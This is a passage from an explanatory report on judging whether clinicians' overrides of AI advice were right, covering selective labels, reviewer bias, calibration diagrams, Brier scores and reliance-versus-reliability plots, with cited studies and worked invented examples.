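Some researchers instead use statistics to adjust for the missing results. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, discuss methods that assume the results are "missing at random". This means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who were tested don't differ systematically from those who were not. The assumption is doubtful for overrides. A clinician may reject the AI's advice and order a biopsy because of something she noticed but didn't write down. *Identification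 and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same concern about judges, and it reports bounds for cases where the assumption fails.

### Treatment that changes the outcome

More testing doesn't help when the decision changes the patient's outcome. Suppose an AI rates a patient's risk of sepsis as low, and the doctor overrides it and gives antibiotics. If the patient stays well, the antibiotics may have prevented sepsis, or the AI may have been right. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes this problem from selective labels, its term for outcomes recorded only after certain decisions. In the sepsis example, an outcome is recorded for every patient, but only for the decision the doctor made.

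A doctor's decision can even cause the outcome that makes it look correct. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of doctors who predict whether comatose patients will recover when deciding whether to extend life support. If an AI predicts recovery but the doctor disagrees and withdraws life support, the patient's death will seem to confirm the doctor's prediction. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of this kind and separates patients whose outcome is certain from those whose outcome is uncertain. For the uncertain group, it compares the AI's predictions with experts' guesses about what would otherwise have happened.

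Clinicians face the same difficulty when they try to learn from their own results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026, *PLOS Digital Health*) tested this with 223 physicians (not the 223 dermatologists described earlier). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. They then rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

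| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Share treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Share treated, "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Mean rating, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Mean rating, "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

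In both experiments, the physicians rated the drug about 20 points more effective for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second, they also thought an ineffective drug worked.

The label affected which patients the physicians treated, and therefore which outcomes they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. To discover that the drug did nothing, the physician had to compare that recovery rate with the rate among the six or seven untreated patients in the group. Physicians who treated more patients also tended to rate the drug as more effective, although this correlation does not prove that treating more patients caused the higher ratings.

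The difference between the two groups is stronger evidence than the ratings alone. The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it, but some physicians may instead have rated how often treated patients recovered. That would explain why the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, but not why the same drug got a lower rating in the other group, where treated patients recovered just as often.

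The experiments don't show that AI labels mislead physicians more than other labels would, because no comparison group saw labels from another source. Lay participants in an earlier experiment by the same team made the same mistakes. The physicians reported their own profession in an online survey. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that these physicians may have had good reason to trust the label, because they knew nothing else about the disease. Even so, a hospital should not rely on clinicians' impressions of whether following or overriding the AI has worked.

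### What reviewers know when they judge

When no test can show who was right, researchers often ask experts to decide. If the experts can see the AI's output, it may influence them as it influences clinicians. Suppose they wrongly side with the AI in 20 of the 95 cases where the clinician was right to override it. Each mistake adds a correct answer to the AI's total and removes one from the clinicians'. The AI's measured accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, the clinicians' falls from 78.5% to 76.5%, and the share of overrides judged right drops from 46% to 37%.

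Researchers call this reference standard review bias. They call it incorporation bias when the result being tested is part of the reference standard. *Can we trust published evidence on point-of-care tests for cholesterol?* raises both concerns about studies of cholesterol tests.

A reference standard can also rely too heavily on the same input as the AI. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the AI analysed, and in one other it was unclear. Those 33 studies measure whether the AI agrees with human readers, who may miss the same disease the AI misses. A dentist who correctly overrode the AI after examining the patient could be marked wrong because the image showed nothing.

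Knowing how the patient fared can also distort a reviewer's judgement. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis seemed at the time, which is called hindsight bias. In outcome bias, reviewers judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee GPs scored written cases from 1 to 10. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence about the outcome. The average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, close to the scale's cut-off of 5 for insufficient performance.

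These effects may be stronger in real reviews. *Using case vignettes*, a study of judgements about emergency care, suggests that a full patient record gives reviewers more chances to find details that seem to have predicted a bad outcome.

Blinded adjudication reduces these problems. In the Ugandan study, at least two members of a seven-person panel read each full scan without knowing the nurse's result, and a third settled any disagreement. For overrides, reviewers should not see the AI's advice or know which answer the clinician chose. A later outcome, such as a cancer diagnosis six months on, may help to establish whether the override was right, but reviewers should not know about it when they judge whether the override was reasonable at the time.

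### How reviewers judged overrides of medication alerts

Most reviews of overrides concern rule-based medication alerts, and they ask whether each override was "appropriate". In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was between 83% and 100% for allergy alerts, but between 0% and 84% for drug interactions and between 12% and 87.5% for warnings about kidney function. (These ranges come from the individual studies in the review's table. Its abstract gives slightly different ones.)

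Teams of doctors, pharmacists and nurses usually drew up criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and earlier research. Reviewers, most often pharmacists, then checked the prescriber's reason against the criteria and the patient's chart. The verdict therefore depends on what the chart contains and on how much weight the criteria give to the prescriber's stated intentions. Slight and colleagues judged 338 of 496 overrides (68%) appropriate, but in 78 of those the promised monitoring was missing from the records. Counting those 78 as inappropriate would have lowered the share to 52%.

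Poly and colleagues cite an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues (2018), which found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. But if the reviewers knew about these events when they judged the overrides, hindsight could account for part of the difference.

A high share of appropriate overrides may also reflect the quality of the alerts more than the doctors' judgment. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. They chose the alerts from 20 types that doctors often overrode, and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, and 340 of these overrides (96%) were justified. But so few alerts were relevant that overriding at random would have been right 93% of the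 time. More worryingly, doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

The chart review also changed which responses counted as overrides. The computer log had classed 182 of the 382 alerts as not overridden, but doctors had overridden at least 155 of these, often by cancelling the order and prescribing the same thing again within 48 hours.

Experts may disagree about whether an override was appropriate. Researchers usually use kappa to measure their agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97, but Park and colleagues found only 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was appropriate.

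Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases get the same verdict. If two reviewers each call 92% of responses appropriate, they will agree on 85% by chance. A kappa of 0.28 then means they agree on about 89%. However, each would confirm only about a third of the responses the other called inappropriate, which are the cases that matter most for patient safety.

A consensus discussion produces a single verdict but can hide this uncertainty. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, recommends measuring agreement and repeating the analysis with other plausible labels. If experts in the invented example were split on 20 of the 205 overrides and agreed that 85 of the rest were right, the share of right overrides would be between 41% and 51%, and the hospital could not tell whether overrides raised or lowered accuracy.

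### Randomising whether clinicians see the advice

Researchers can sometimes measure whether advice reduces errors without knowing the truth in every case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show how in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* A computer produces advice for every case, but the decision-maker sees it in only a random half. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so about the same number of people in each would have done well without intervention.

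Suppose doctors see the AI's advice when deciding whether to treat 1,000 patients but not when deciding for another 1,000, and the hospital learns outcomes only for untreated patients.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated and fell ill | 50 | 45 |
| Untreated and stayed well | 650 | 675 |
| Treated | 300 | 280 |

With the advice, five fewer patients per 1,000 fell ill after being left untreated, and 25 more stayed well without treatment. Both groups had about the same number of patients who would have stayed well untreated, so about 25 fewer per 1,000 must have been treated needlessly. Errors therefore fell by about 30 per 1,000, although nobody knows how many of the treated patients in either group needed treatment.

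The method assumes that the advice affects patients only through the doctor's decision, and that seeing advice in one case does not change decisions in others. The second assumption could fail if doctors apply what they learn from the AI to cases without advice. The method also counts treatment as correct for anyone who would have fallen ill without it, even if the treatment could not have helped.

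Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design in 1,891 bail hearings in Wisconsin. Judges disagreed with the algorithm in 30.1% of cases when they did not see its recommendation and 24.5% when they did. Seeing the recommendation therefore made judges agree with the algorithm slightly more often, but did not significantly change their error rate. The researchers could calculate only bounds on the algorithm's own error rate, because nobody observed what would have happened if it had released people whom the judges had given cash bail. For failures to appear in court and new violent crimes, these bounds still showed that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judges.

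The researchers can also test which relative weights on the two kinds of error would make the advice worthwhile, so a hospital does not have to choose a single value of *c* in advance. But the design measures the average effect of showing the advice, not whether a particular override was right. A hospital that wants to learn from individual overrides still needs follow-up or blinded review.

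## How a calibration diagram is built and read

Scoring an override as right or wrong leaves out how sure the AI and the clinician were. Many AI systems show a confidence or a probability with their advice, and a clinician could override more sensibly if she knew that "90%" meant nine times out of ten. A calibration diagram tests this by plotting how often an event happened against the probability that the AI or the clinician had stated for it.

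*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, notes that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. They usually report discrimination instead, which is how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk. But two models can rank patients equally well and still lead to very different treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost identical AUCs (0.771 and 0.776). One was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat 110 men per 1,000 using the calibrated model and 206 per 1,000 using the other.

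### From predictions to a plot

A researcher builds the diagram by collecting the stated probability and the outcome for every case, grouping cases with similar probabilities, and calculating how often the outcome occurred in each group. Each group becomes a point, with its average stated probability on the horizontal axis and its observed frequency on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated predictions would lie on the diagonal. The researcher adds an interval to each point, and a histogram along the bottom shows how many cases each point represents.

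Suppose the AI in the invented data set gives its confidence in each of its 1,000 answers as 70%, 80% or 90%.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Observed accuracy | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 250 | 150 | 60% | 54–66% | 10 points over-confident |
| 80% | 350 | 270 | 77.1% | 73–82% | 2.9 points over-confident |
| 90% | 400 | 380 | 95% | 93–97% | 5 points under-confident |

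Points below the diagonal show over-confidence and points above it show under-confidence. The gap in the 80% band could be due to chance, because its interval includes 80%. The gaps in the other two bands are too large for chance to explain.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps in one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |observed − stated|

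For the AI, this gives 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.029 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.055, so the stated confidence is off by 5.5 percentage points on average. The AI's average confidence (81.5%) is only 1.5 points above its accuracy (80%), because under-confidence in one band partly cancels over-confidence in the other two.

The diagram shows how closely the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A separate plot is needed to show whether clinicians accept advice more often at 90% confidence than at 70%.

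Some diagrams draw the interval around the diagonal instead of around the points. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call this a consistency band. It shows how far the points could stray from the diagonal by chance if the predictions were perfectly calibrated. For 350 cases predicted at 80%, the observed rate would usually fall between 76% and 84%. The observed 77.1% is inside that range, so the band and the interval in the table lead to the same conclusion.

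### Confidence in an answer and probability of disease

An AI that is 90% confident a scan is clear puts the probability of disease at 10%. On a yes-or-no question, confidence in the chosen answer runs from 50% to 100%, while the probability of disease runs from 0% to 100%. Each measure needs its own diagram, and the two diagrams can give different impressions of the same predictions.

Suppose that, of the 400 cases in the AI's 90% band, it called 100 diseased and 300 clear, and all 20 of its errors were false alarms. The confidence diagram shows these cases as one point, at 95% accuracy against 90% stated confidence, so the AI looks too cautious. The disease diagram shows them as two points. Of the 100 patients given a 90% probability of disease, 80 had it, and of the 300 given a 10% probability, none did. Both points lie below the diagonal, so the AI overstated the risk of disease in both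 groups.

A clinician needs the confidence diagram to decide whether to believe an answer, and the disease diagram to weigh the risk of disease against the harms of treatment. If an axis is labelled only "predicted probability", readers may not be able to tell which diagram they are looking at.

### Intercept, slope and curves

With few cases, a researcher can summarise calibration with a straight line on the log-odds scale:

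log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the stated probability

The calibration slope is *b*, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated, while a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. To get the calibration intercept, the researcher fixes *b* at 1 and estimates *a* again. The intercept's target is 0, and a negative value means the predictions are too high overall.

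The AI's confidence figures have an intercept of −0.10 and a slope of about 1.8. The intercept is negative because the AI is slightly over-confident on average. The slope is high because the stated figures run only from 70% to 90%, while the observed accuracy runs from 60% to 95%. The AI's confidence bands therefore separate correct answers from incorrect ones better than one would expect from the stated figures.

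Real models make both kinds of error. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested a model that estimates the probability of cancer in women with an ovarian tumour. Of 894 women, 434 had cancer, 23% more than the sum of the model's probabilities. The intercept was 0.81 and the slope 0.93, so the estimates had about the right spread but were too low. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model of coronary artery disease that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 at an Austrian hospital. Its estimates were too high and too extreme, even though the disease was more common there than among the patients used to develop the model.

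The points can curve away from the diagonal even when the intercept and slope are both at their ideal values. A smoothed curve can show this without grouping the cases, because it estimates the observed frequency at each stated probability from cases with similar probabilities. The average distance between this curve and the diagonal is the integrated calibration index, a smoothed counterpart of the ECE. But the curve depends on how much smoothing the researcher chooses, and it needs plenty of data. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without.

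Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which needs no such choice. It assumes only that the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Suppose patients with stated risks of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% have the disease 10%, 40%, 20% and 50% of the time, with equal numbers at each level. The drop from 40% to 20% violates the assumption, so the method merges those two groups and gives both a frequency of 30%. The curve then runs 10%, 30%, 30%, 50%. The assumption is reasonable for most models, but the method would hide a real dip, such as one caused by some clinicians entering "50%" to mean they have no idea.

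### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For the AI's confidence, the outcome is whether the AI's answer is correct, so the squared difference at 90% confidence is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one.

The score splits into three parts:

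Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal. Resolution is the average squared distance between each band's observed frequency and the overall frequency, so it is higher when the predictions separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.8 × 0.2, and depends only on the cases.

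| | AI's stated confidence | "80%" for every case |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.0038 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0193 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Brier score | 0.1445 | 0.1600 |

An AI that attached "80%" to every answer and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Similarly, a model that gives every patient the prevalence of the disease as their risk is calibrated but useless for telling which patients are at higher risk. The bands in the example are miscalibrated but more informative, which the Brier score reflects and the ECE doesn't.

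The split is exact here because the AI uses only three values. When predictions can take any value, researchers usually sort them into bins first. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the three parts then add up to the Brier score of the binned predictions, not the original ones. Brier scores from different hospitals are hard to compare because the uncertainty part changes with prevalence. An AI that always predicts the prevalence gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the patients have the disease and 0.09 when a tenth do.

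### How the diagram can mislead

Small bins are the most common problem. If a bin contains 25 cases and the true frequency is 80%, the observed frequency has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. This noise also inflates the ECE, because every gap counts as positive. With 25 cases in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.06, slightly higher than that of the miscalibrated AI in the example.

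Changing the bins can change the result too. If a researcher merged the AI's 80% and 90% bands, the ECE would fall from 0.055 to 0.035, because over-confidence in one would offset under-confidence in the other. Merging all three bands would reduce it to 0.015. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got drastically different diagrams.

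Rare diseases cause a further difficulty, which Strong, Men and Noble (2025) discuss in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*. Suppose a model gives 950 patients a risk of 2%, which is correct, and 50 patients a risk of 80%, but only 20 of those 50 (40%) have the disease. The ECE is only 0.02, although the predicted risk for the flagged patients is twice the observed rate. Bins with equal numbers of patients don't solve this. In bins of 100, the 50 flagged patients would share a bin with 50 low-risk ones, and the diagram would show a point at a predicted risk of 41%, although the model gave no patient that risk.

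Strong and colleagues propose a version of the ECE that gives sparse bins more weight, but with their settings it would raise the error in this example only from 0.02 to 0.026. The diagram, with the number of cases beside each point, shows the problem far more clearly. Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance lists the calibration plot, but not the ECE, among the essentials to report.

A study can also make a good model look miscalibrated by including a larger share of diseased patients than a clinic would see. Researchers often do this because a disease that affects 5% of patients would otherwise require a very large sample. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, so that 20 have the disease and 80 don't. To raise the overall prevalence from 5% to 50%, the researchers keep every diseased patient and only one in 19 of the healthy ones. About four of the 80 healthy patients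 remain, so 20 of the 24 patients left, or 83%, have the disease, though the model gave each a risk of 20%.

The model would appear to greatly underestimate risk, with a calibration intercept of about 2.9, although the slope would still be 1. If the researchers know the sampling rates, they can correct the diagram by counting each healthy patient 19 times. Clinicians who assume the prevalence they see in everyday practice will also seem to underestimate risk, while those who notice the unusual mix of cases may adjust. The study therefore can't show how well calibrated clinicians are in their own clinics.

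### Clinicians' own probabilities

Researchers can draw the same kind of diagram for clinicians, one for their judgements before the advice and one for those after it. Suppose the average confidence of clinicians in the invented data set rises from 78% to 88% after they see the AI's answer. Their accuracy rises from 75% to 78.5%, so the advice has helped them, but their over-confidence has grown from 3 percentage points to 9.5.

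The data also show how clinicians' confidence should change after seeing the AI's advice. A clinician's initial answer is right in 625 of the 700 cases where the AI agrees with it (89%) and in 125 of the 300 where the AI disagrees (42%). If clinicians know nothing else about a case, agreement should raise their confidence above the original 75%, and disagreement should lower it below 50%. On a yes-or-no question, they should then switch to the AI's answer when it disagrees with theirs.

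Comparing the two diagrams point by point can mislead, because the same point can cover different cases before and after the advice. If a clinician raises her confidence in a case from 60% to 80%, for example, that case moves from the "60%" point to the "80%" point. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is calculated over the same cases both times.

Clinicians' probabilities also tend to be coarse. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants moved a continuous slider, but the screen divided it into six labelled ranges, such as "Unlikely" (30–50%) and "Possible" (50–70%). A radiologist who would ordinarily call a 35% chance "possible" had to either accept a different label or report a different probability. If a study records only the labels, the researcher has to assign a probability to each one. Using the midpoint of 60% for every "possible" would make radiologists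 who meant 52% look 8 points over-confident. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with midpoints, and the pattern of results stayed the same.

Each clinician usually reads too few cases for an individual diagram. Most of the radiologists in that experiment read 15 cases under each condition. If 15% of patients have a finding, a diagram for one radiologist would include about two patients who had it.

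Pooling the clinicians' ratings gives larger samples but can hide opposite errors. If one radiologist is right in 95 of the 100 cases she rates at 80% confidence, and another is right in 65 of 100, their combined point falls on the diagonal. Pooled data also contain less information than their size suggests. The experiment produced 314,400 probabilities for the findings on which the AI gave a prediction, but they concern only 324 patients. The usual confidence intervals assume independent cases, so they would be far too narrow.

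### The radiology experiment

The experiment had four conditions, one for each combination of AI advice and clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues divided the 227 radiologists among three designs, because no single design could both measure the average effect of the AI and show how individual judgements changed.

| Radiologists | Cases each | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Different cases with and without the AI | Doesn't show how a radiologist's view of one patient changed |
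| 33 | 60 | The same cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a case |
| 35 | 50 | The same cases, first without the AI and then with it | Mixes the AI's effect with that of a second look |

Memory does not seem to have biased the results, since radiologists moved towards an AI prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen only in an earlier session. Giving some participants the chance to win a $120 bonus, under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities, made no significant difference to their accuracy.

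The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The radiologists gave these findings an average probability of 23%, but only 14.7% were present according to the reference standard. They seem to have overstated the probability by about 8 percentage points.

Much of that gap may come from the reference standard, which counted a finding as present only if five experts gave it an average probability above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a cut-off of 30%, which changed the classification in about 6% of cases. Lowering the cut-off can only change a finding from absent to present, so if that share applies to these two findings, their prevalence rises to about 21% and most of the overstatement disappears. The share of X-rays counted as abnormal depended even more on the standard. It was 19.4% by the five experts'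 average and 50.6% by the participants' own average.

The AI's probabilities also seem to have been too high. In the largest of the three designs, they averaged about 31%, while the prevalence of the conditions in the same table ranged from 13% to 19%. Radiologists had little chance to discover this. Before they started, they saw the AI's accuracy, its AUC, and 50 X-rays with its predictions, but an AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it would stay the same if every probability were doubled.

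### Why better probabilities can score worse

The AI did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, but that result depends partly on how the researchers measured error. They mainly used the absolute difference between the stated probability and the reference standard, which was either 0 or 1. Under this measure, a radiologist who is unsure can expect a lower error by rounding to 0 or 1 than by reporting the uncertainty honestly.

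Suppose a patient's true chance of disease is 20%, and the AI persuades a radiologist to raise her estimate from 5% to 20%. Her expected absolute error rises from 0.23 to 0.32 even though her new estimate is correct, but her expected Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.16. Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance calls average absolute error "improper" because a wrong probability can score better than the correct one.

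The choice of standard also affected the experiment's result. With the 0-or-1 standard, the AI's predictions raised the average error by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. With the experts' average probability as the standard, which doesn't penalise a well-judged 20%, the AI reduced the error by 0.6 points, from 18.3. With a standard built from other participants' readings of the images alone, it increased the error by 1.9 points. The AI's average effect was small on every standard, but its direction is uncertain.

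Agarwal and colleagues report that uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate, and that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure but harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. The first finding is better established because it also appears in the radiologists' yes-or-no decisions about follow-up. For the second, the researchers grouped cases by the radiologists' own unaided probabilities, and regression to the mean would make an unusually low probability rise on a second reading even without the AI.

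### How radiologists departed from correct updating

Agarwal and colleagues compared three models of how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. The best fit was the model described earlier, in which radiologists treat the AI as an independent source and give its evidence too little weight.

In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI as independent would push a radiologist in the wrong direction, because the AI's prediction alone pointed the opposite way from the information it added to her reading. In these cases, seeing the AI's prediction raised radiologists' errors by 4.2 points. In another 25.1%, where the model predicted that the AI would help, errors fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, where the model made no firm prediction, errors rose by 3.2 points. These effects nearly cancel out, which fits the lack of any average improvement.

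The low weight on the AI's evidence is less certain than the finding about independence. The model uses the radiologists' unaided probabilities as stated, so if a radiologist's "5%" really means 15%, the estimate of how much evidence she had is wrong. When the researchers recalibrated these probabilities, the weight on the AI's evidence rose from 0.26 to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own fell from 0.88 to 0.64, so the radiologists no longer seemed to favour their own evidence by much. The model that treats the AI as independent still fitted better than its rivals, though less well than before.

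The AI's own miscalibration may also explain some of the errors. A radiologist who takes a prediction of 30% literally, when only 15% of such patients have the condition, will raise her estimate too far even if her reasoning is sound. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists updated incorrectly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing some radiologists the original probabilities and others recalibrated ones.

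### Whether well-calibrated radiologists gain more

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data to test whether radiologists who judge their own accuracy well benefit more from the AI. Martin converted each probability into a yes-or-no answer with a confidence, so a 10% chance of disease became "absent" with 90% confidence. A radiologist's calibration score was the gap between her average confidence and her accuracy.

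Across 15 findings, accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. High accuracy was easy to reach for 13 of these findings because their average prevalence was only 4.3%. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have been right in almost 96% of those judgements.

Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy improved more with the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an extra 0.49 percentage points of improvement, about as much as the average gain from the AI. Radiologists who know how often they are wrong may be better at recognising when to defer to the AI.

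The evidence for this is still weak. Calibration was associated with improvement only after Martin adjusted for accuracy, and the association was not statistically significant when every radiologist counted equally (p = 0.054). The association was weaker still when Martin replaced the score with a ten-bin ECE for the probability of disease (p = 0.24). Errors can also cancel out in the original score, as they did in the AI's 1.5-point gap in the invented data. A trial could test the idea directly by training some radiologists to state better-calibrated probabilities before giving all of them the AI.

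## Plotting reliance against the AI's reliability

A reliance-versus-reliability diagram shows whether clinicians follow the AI more often when it is more likely to be right. The researcher sorts the advice into bands, usually by the AI's stated confidence, and plots one point for each band. The horizontal axis shows how often the AI was right and the vertical axis shows how often clinicians followed it.

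The idea comes from research on automation in settings such as cockpits and factories. Lee and See drew a similar graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. They call trust calibrated when it matches capability, as it does on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal show overtrust, and points below it show distrust.

They also describe the resolution of trust, or how finely it distinguishes between levels of capability. A person with poor resolution trusts an excellent system barely more than a bad one, so the curve is nearly flat. Trust can also be too general, as when someone judges a system correctly on average but doesn't notice when it becomes less capable from one moment to the next. Plotting reliance by confidence band tests for this, because the same AI is more reliable on some cases than on others.

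### The 300 disagreements in three bands

In the invented data set, the 300 initial disagreements divide equally among the AI's three confidence bands.

| AI's stated confidence | AI right, all cases | AI right, disagreements only | Clinicians switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% (150/250) | 35% (35/100) | 30% (30/100) |
| 80% | 77% (270/350) | 60% (60/100) | 35% (35/100) |
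| 90% | 95% (380/400) | 80% (80/100) | 40% (40/100) |

The last two columns give the points on the diagram. The clinicians barely responded to how reliable the advice was. From the lowest band to the highest, the AI's reliability rises by 45 percentage points and the switch rate by only 10. Even that rise could be chance, because the difference between the two switch rates has a margin of error of about 13 points.

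### Accuracy among disagreements

The switch rate should be compared with the AI's accuracy in disagreements, but a common mistake is to use its overall accuracy. The AI is right in 175 of the 300 disagreements (58%) and clinicians switched in 35% of them, so the gap is 23 points. Using the AI's overall accuracy of 80% inflates the gap to 45 points, because that figure includes 625 cases where the clinician and the AI both started with the right answer and there was no decision to make about switching.

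For yes-or-no decisions, a researcher can calculate the correct figure from three others:

AI's accuracy in disagreements = ½ + (AI's accuracy − clinicians' accuracy) / (2 × share of cases in disagreement)

In the example, this is 0.5 + 0.05/0.6 = 0.58. The formula works because exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so any difference in overall accuracy between the AI and the clinicians comes entirely from these cases. If the two are equally accurate, the AI is right in half of the disagreements, however accurate it is overall. If the AI is 90% accurate, the clinicians are 92% accurate and they disagree in 10% of cases, the AI is right in only 40% of the disagreements.

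In the 70% band, for example, the AI is right in 60% of all cases but in only 35% of those where a clinician disagrees with it. Clinicians can easily make the same mistake as researchers and judge disputed cases by the AI's overall reliability, because the confidence on the screen describes all cases of that kind.

Plotting agreement instead of switching misleads in the opposite direction. The clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's advice in 795 of the 1,000 cases (79.5%) and the AI was right in 800, so the point lies almost exactly on the diagonal. But clinicians switched to the AI's answer in only 105 of those 795 cases. The other 690 were among the 700 cases in which their initial answer already matched the advice, and they changed their answer in the remaining ten.

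### Whether the points should lie on the diagonal

Lee and See's diagonal describes trust, which is an attitude. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts are distinct. If an AI is right 60% of the time, for example, it makes sense to believe that its next answer has a 60% chance of being right, but not to follow its advice 60% of the time.

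The table compares several ways of handling the 300 disagreements, assuming that all mistakes are equally harmful. Final accuracy includes the 700 cases in which clinician and AI initially agreed, 625 of which end up right.

| Policy | Switch rate in each band | Right answers in 300 disagreements | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0%, 0%, 0% | 125 | 75% |
| What the clinicians did | 30%, 35%, 40% | 160 | 78.5% |
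| Switch at random, as often as the AI is right | 35%, 60%, 80% | 174.5 | 80% |
| Always switch | 100%, 100%, 100% | 175 | 80% |
| Switch only in bands where the AI is usually right | 0%, 100%, 100% | 205 | 83% |
| Always know who is right | 35%, 60%, 80% | 300 | 92.5% |

Clinicians who matched their switch rate to the AI's reliability would land on the diagonal and do no better than by copying the AI every time. In the 80% band, for example, they would switch in a random 60 of the 100 disagreements. About 36 of those switches and 16 of the 40 answers they kept would be right, for a total of 52 correct answers, compared with 60 if they switched every time.

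If clinicians know nothing else about the case, the best policy is to follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. The ideal decision-maker in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* follows the same rule. On the diagram, this policy is a step, with a switch rate of zero where the AI is right in fewer than half of the disagreements and 100% where it is right in more than half. In the 70% band, the AI was right in 35% of disagreements, so clinicians with no other information should not have switched at all. They switched in 30%, which puts their point close to the diagonal and makes them look well calibrated.

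The last row of the table has the same three points as the random policy. A clinician who always knew who was right would switch exactly as often as the AI was right, so their points would also fall on the diagonal. The diagram therefore can't distinguish perfect choices from random ones. It needs to appear beside measures of how well clinicians chose, such as RAIR and RSR.

Real clinicians usually have some information of their own, so their best curve lies between a step and the diagonal. Suppose that in the 80% band they are unsure of their answer in 70 of the 100 disagreements, and the AI is right in 55 of these but in only 5 of the other 30. They should switch to the AI's answer in the 70 and keep their own in the 30, which gives 80 right answers, compared with 60 if they always switched.

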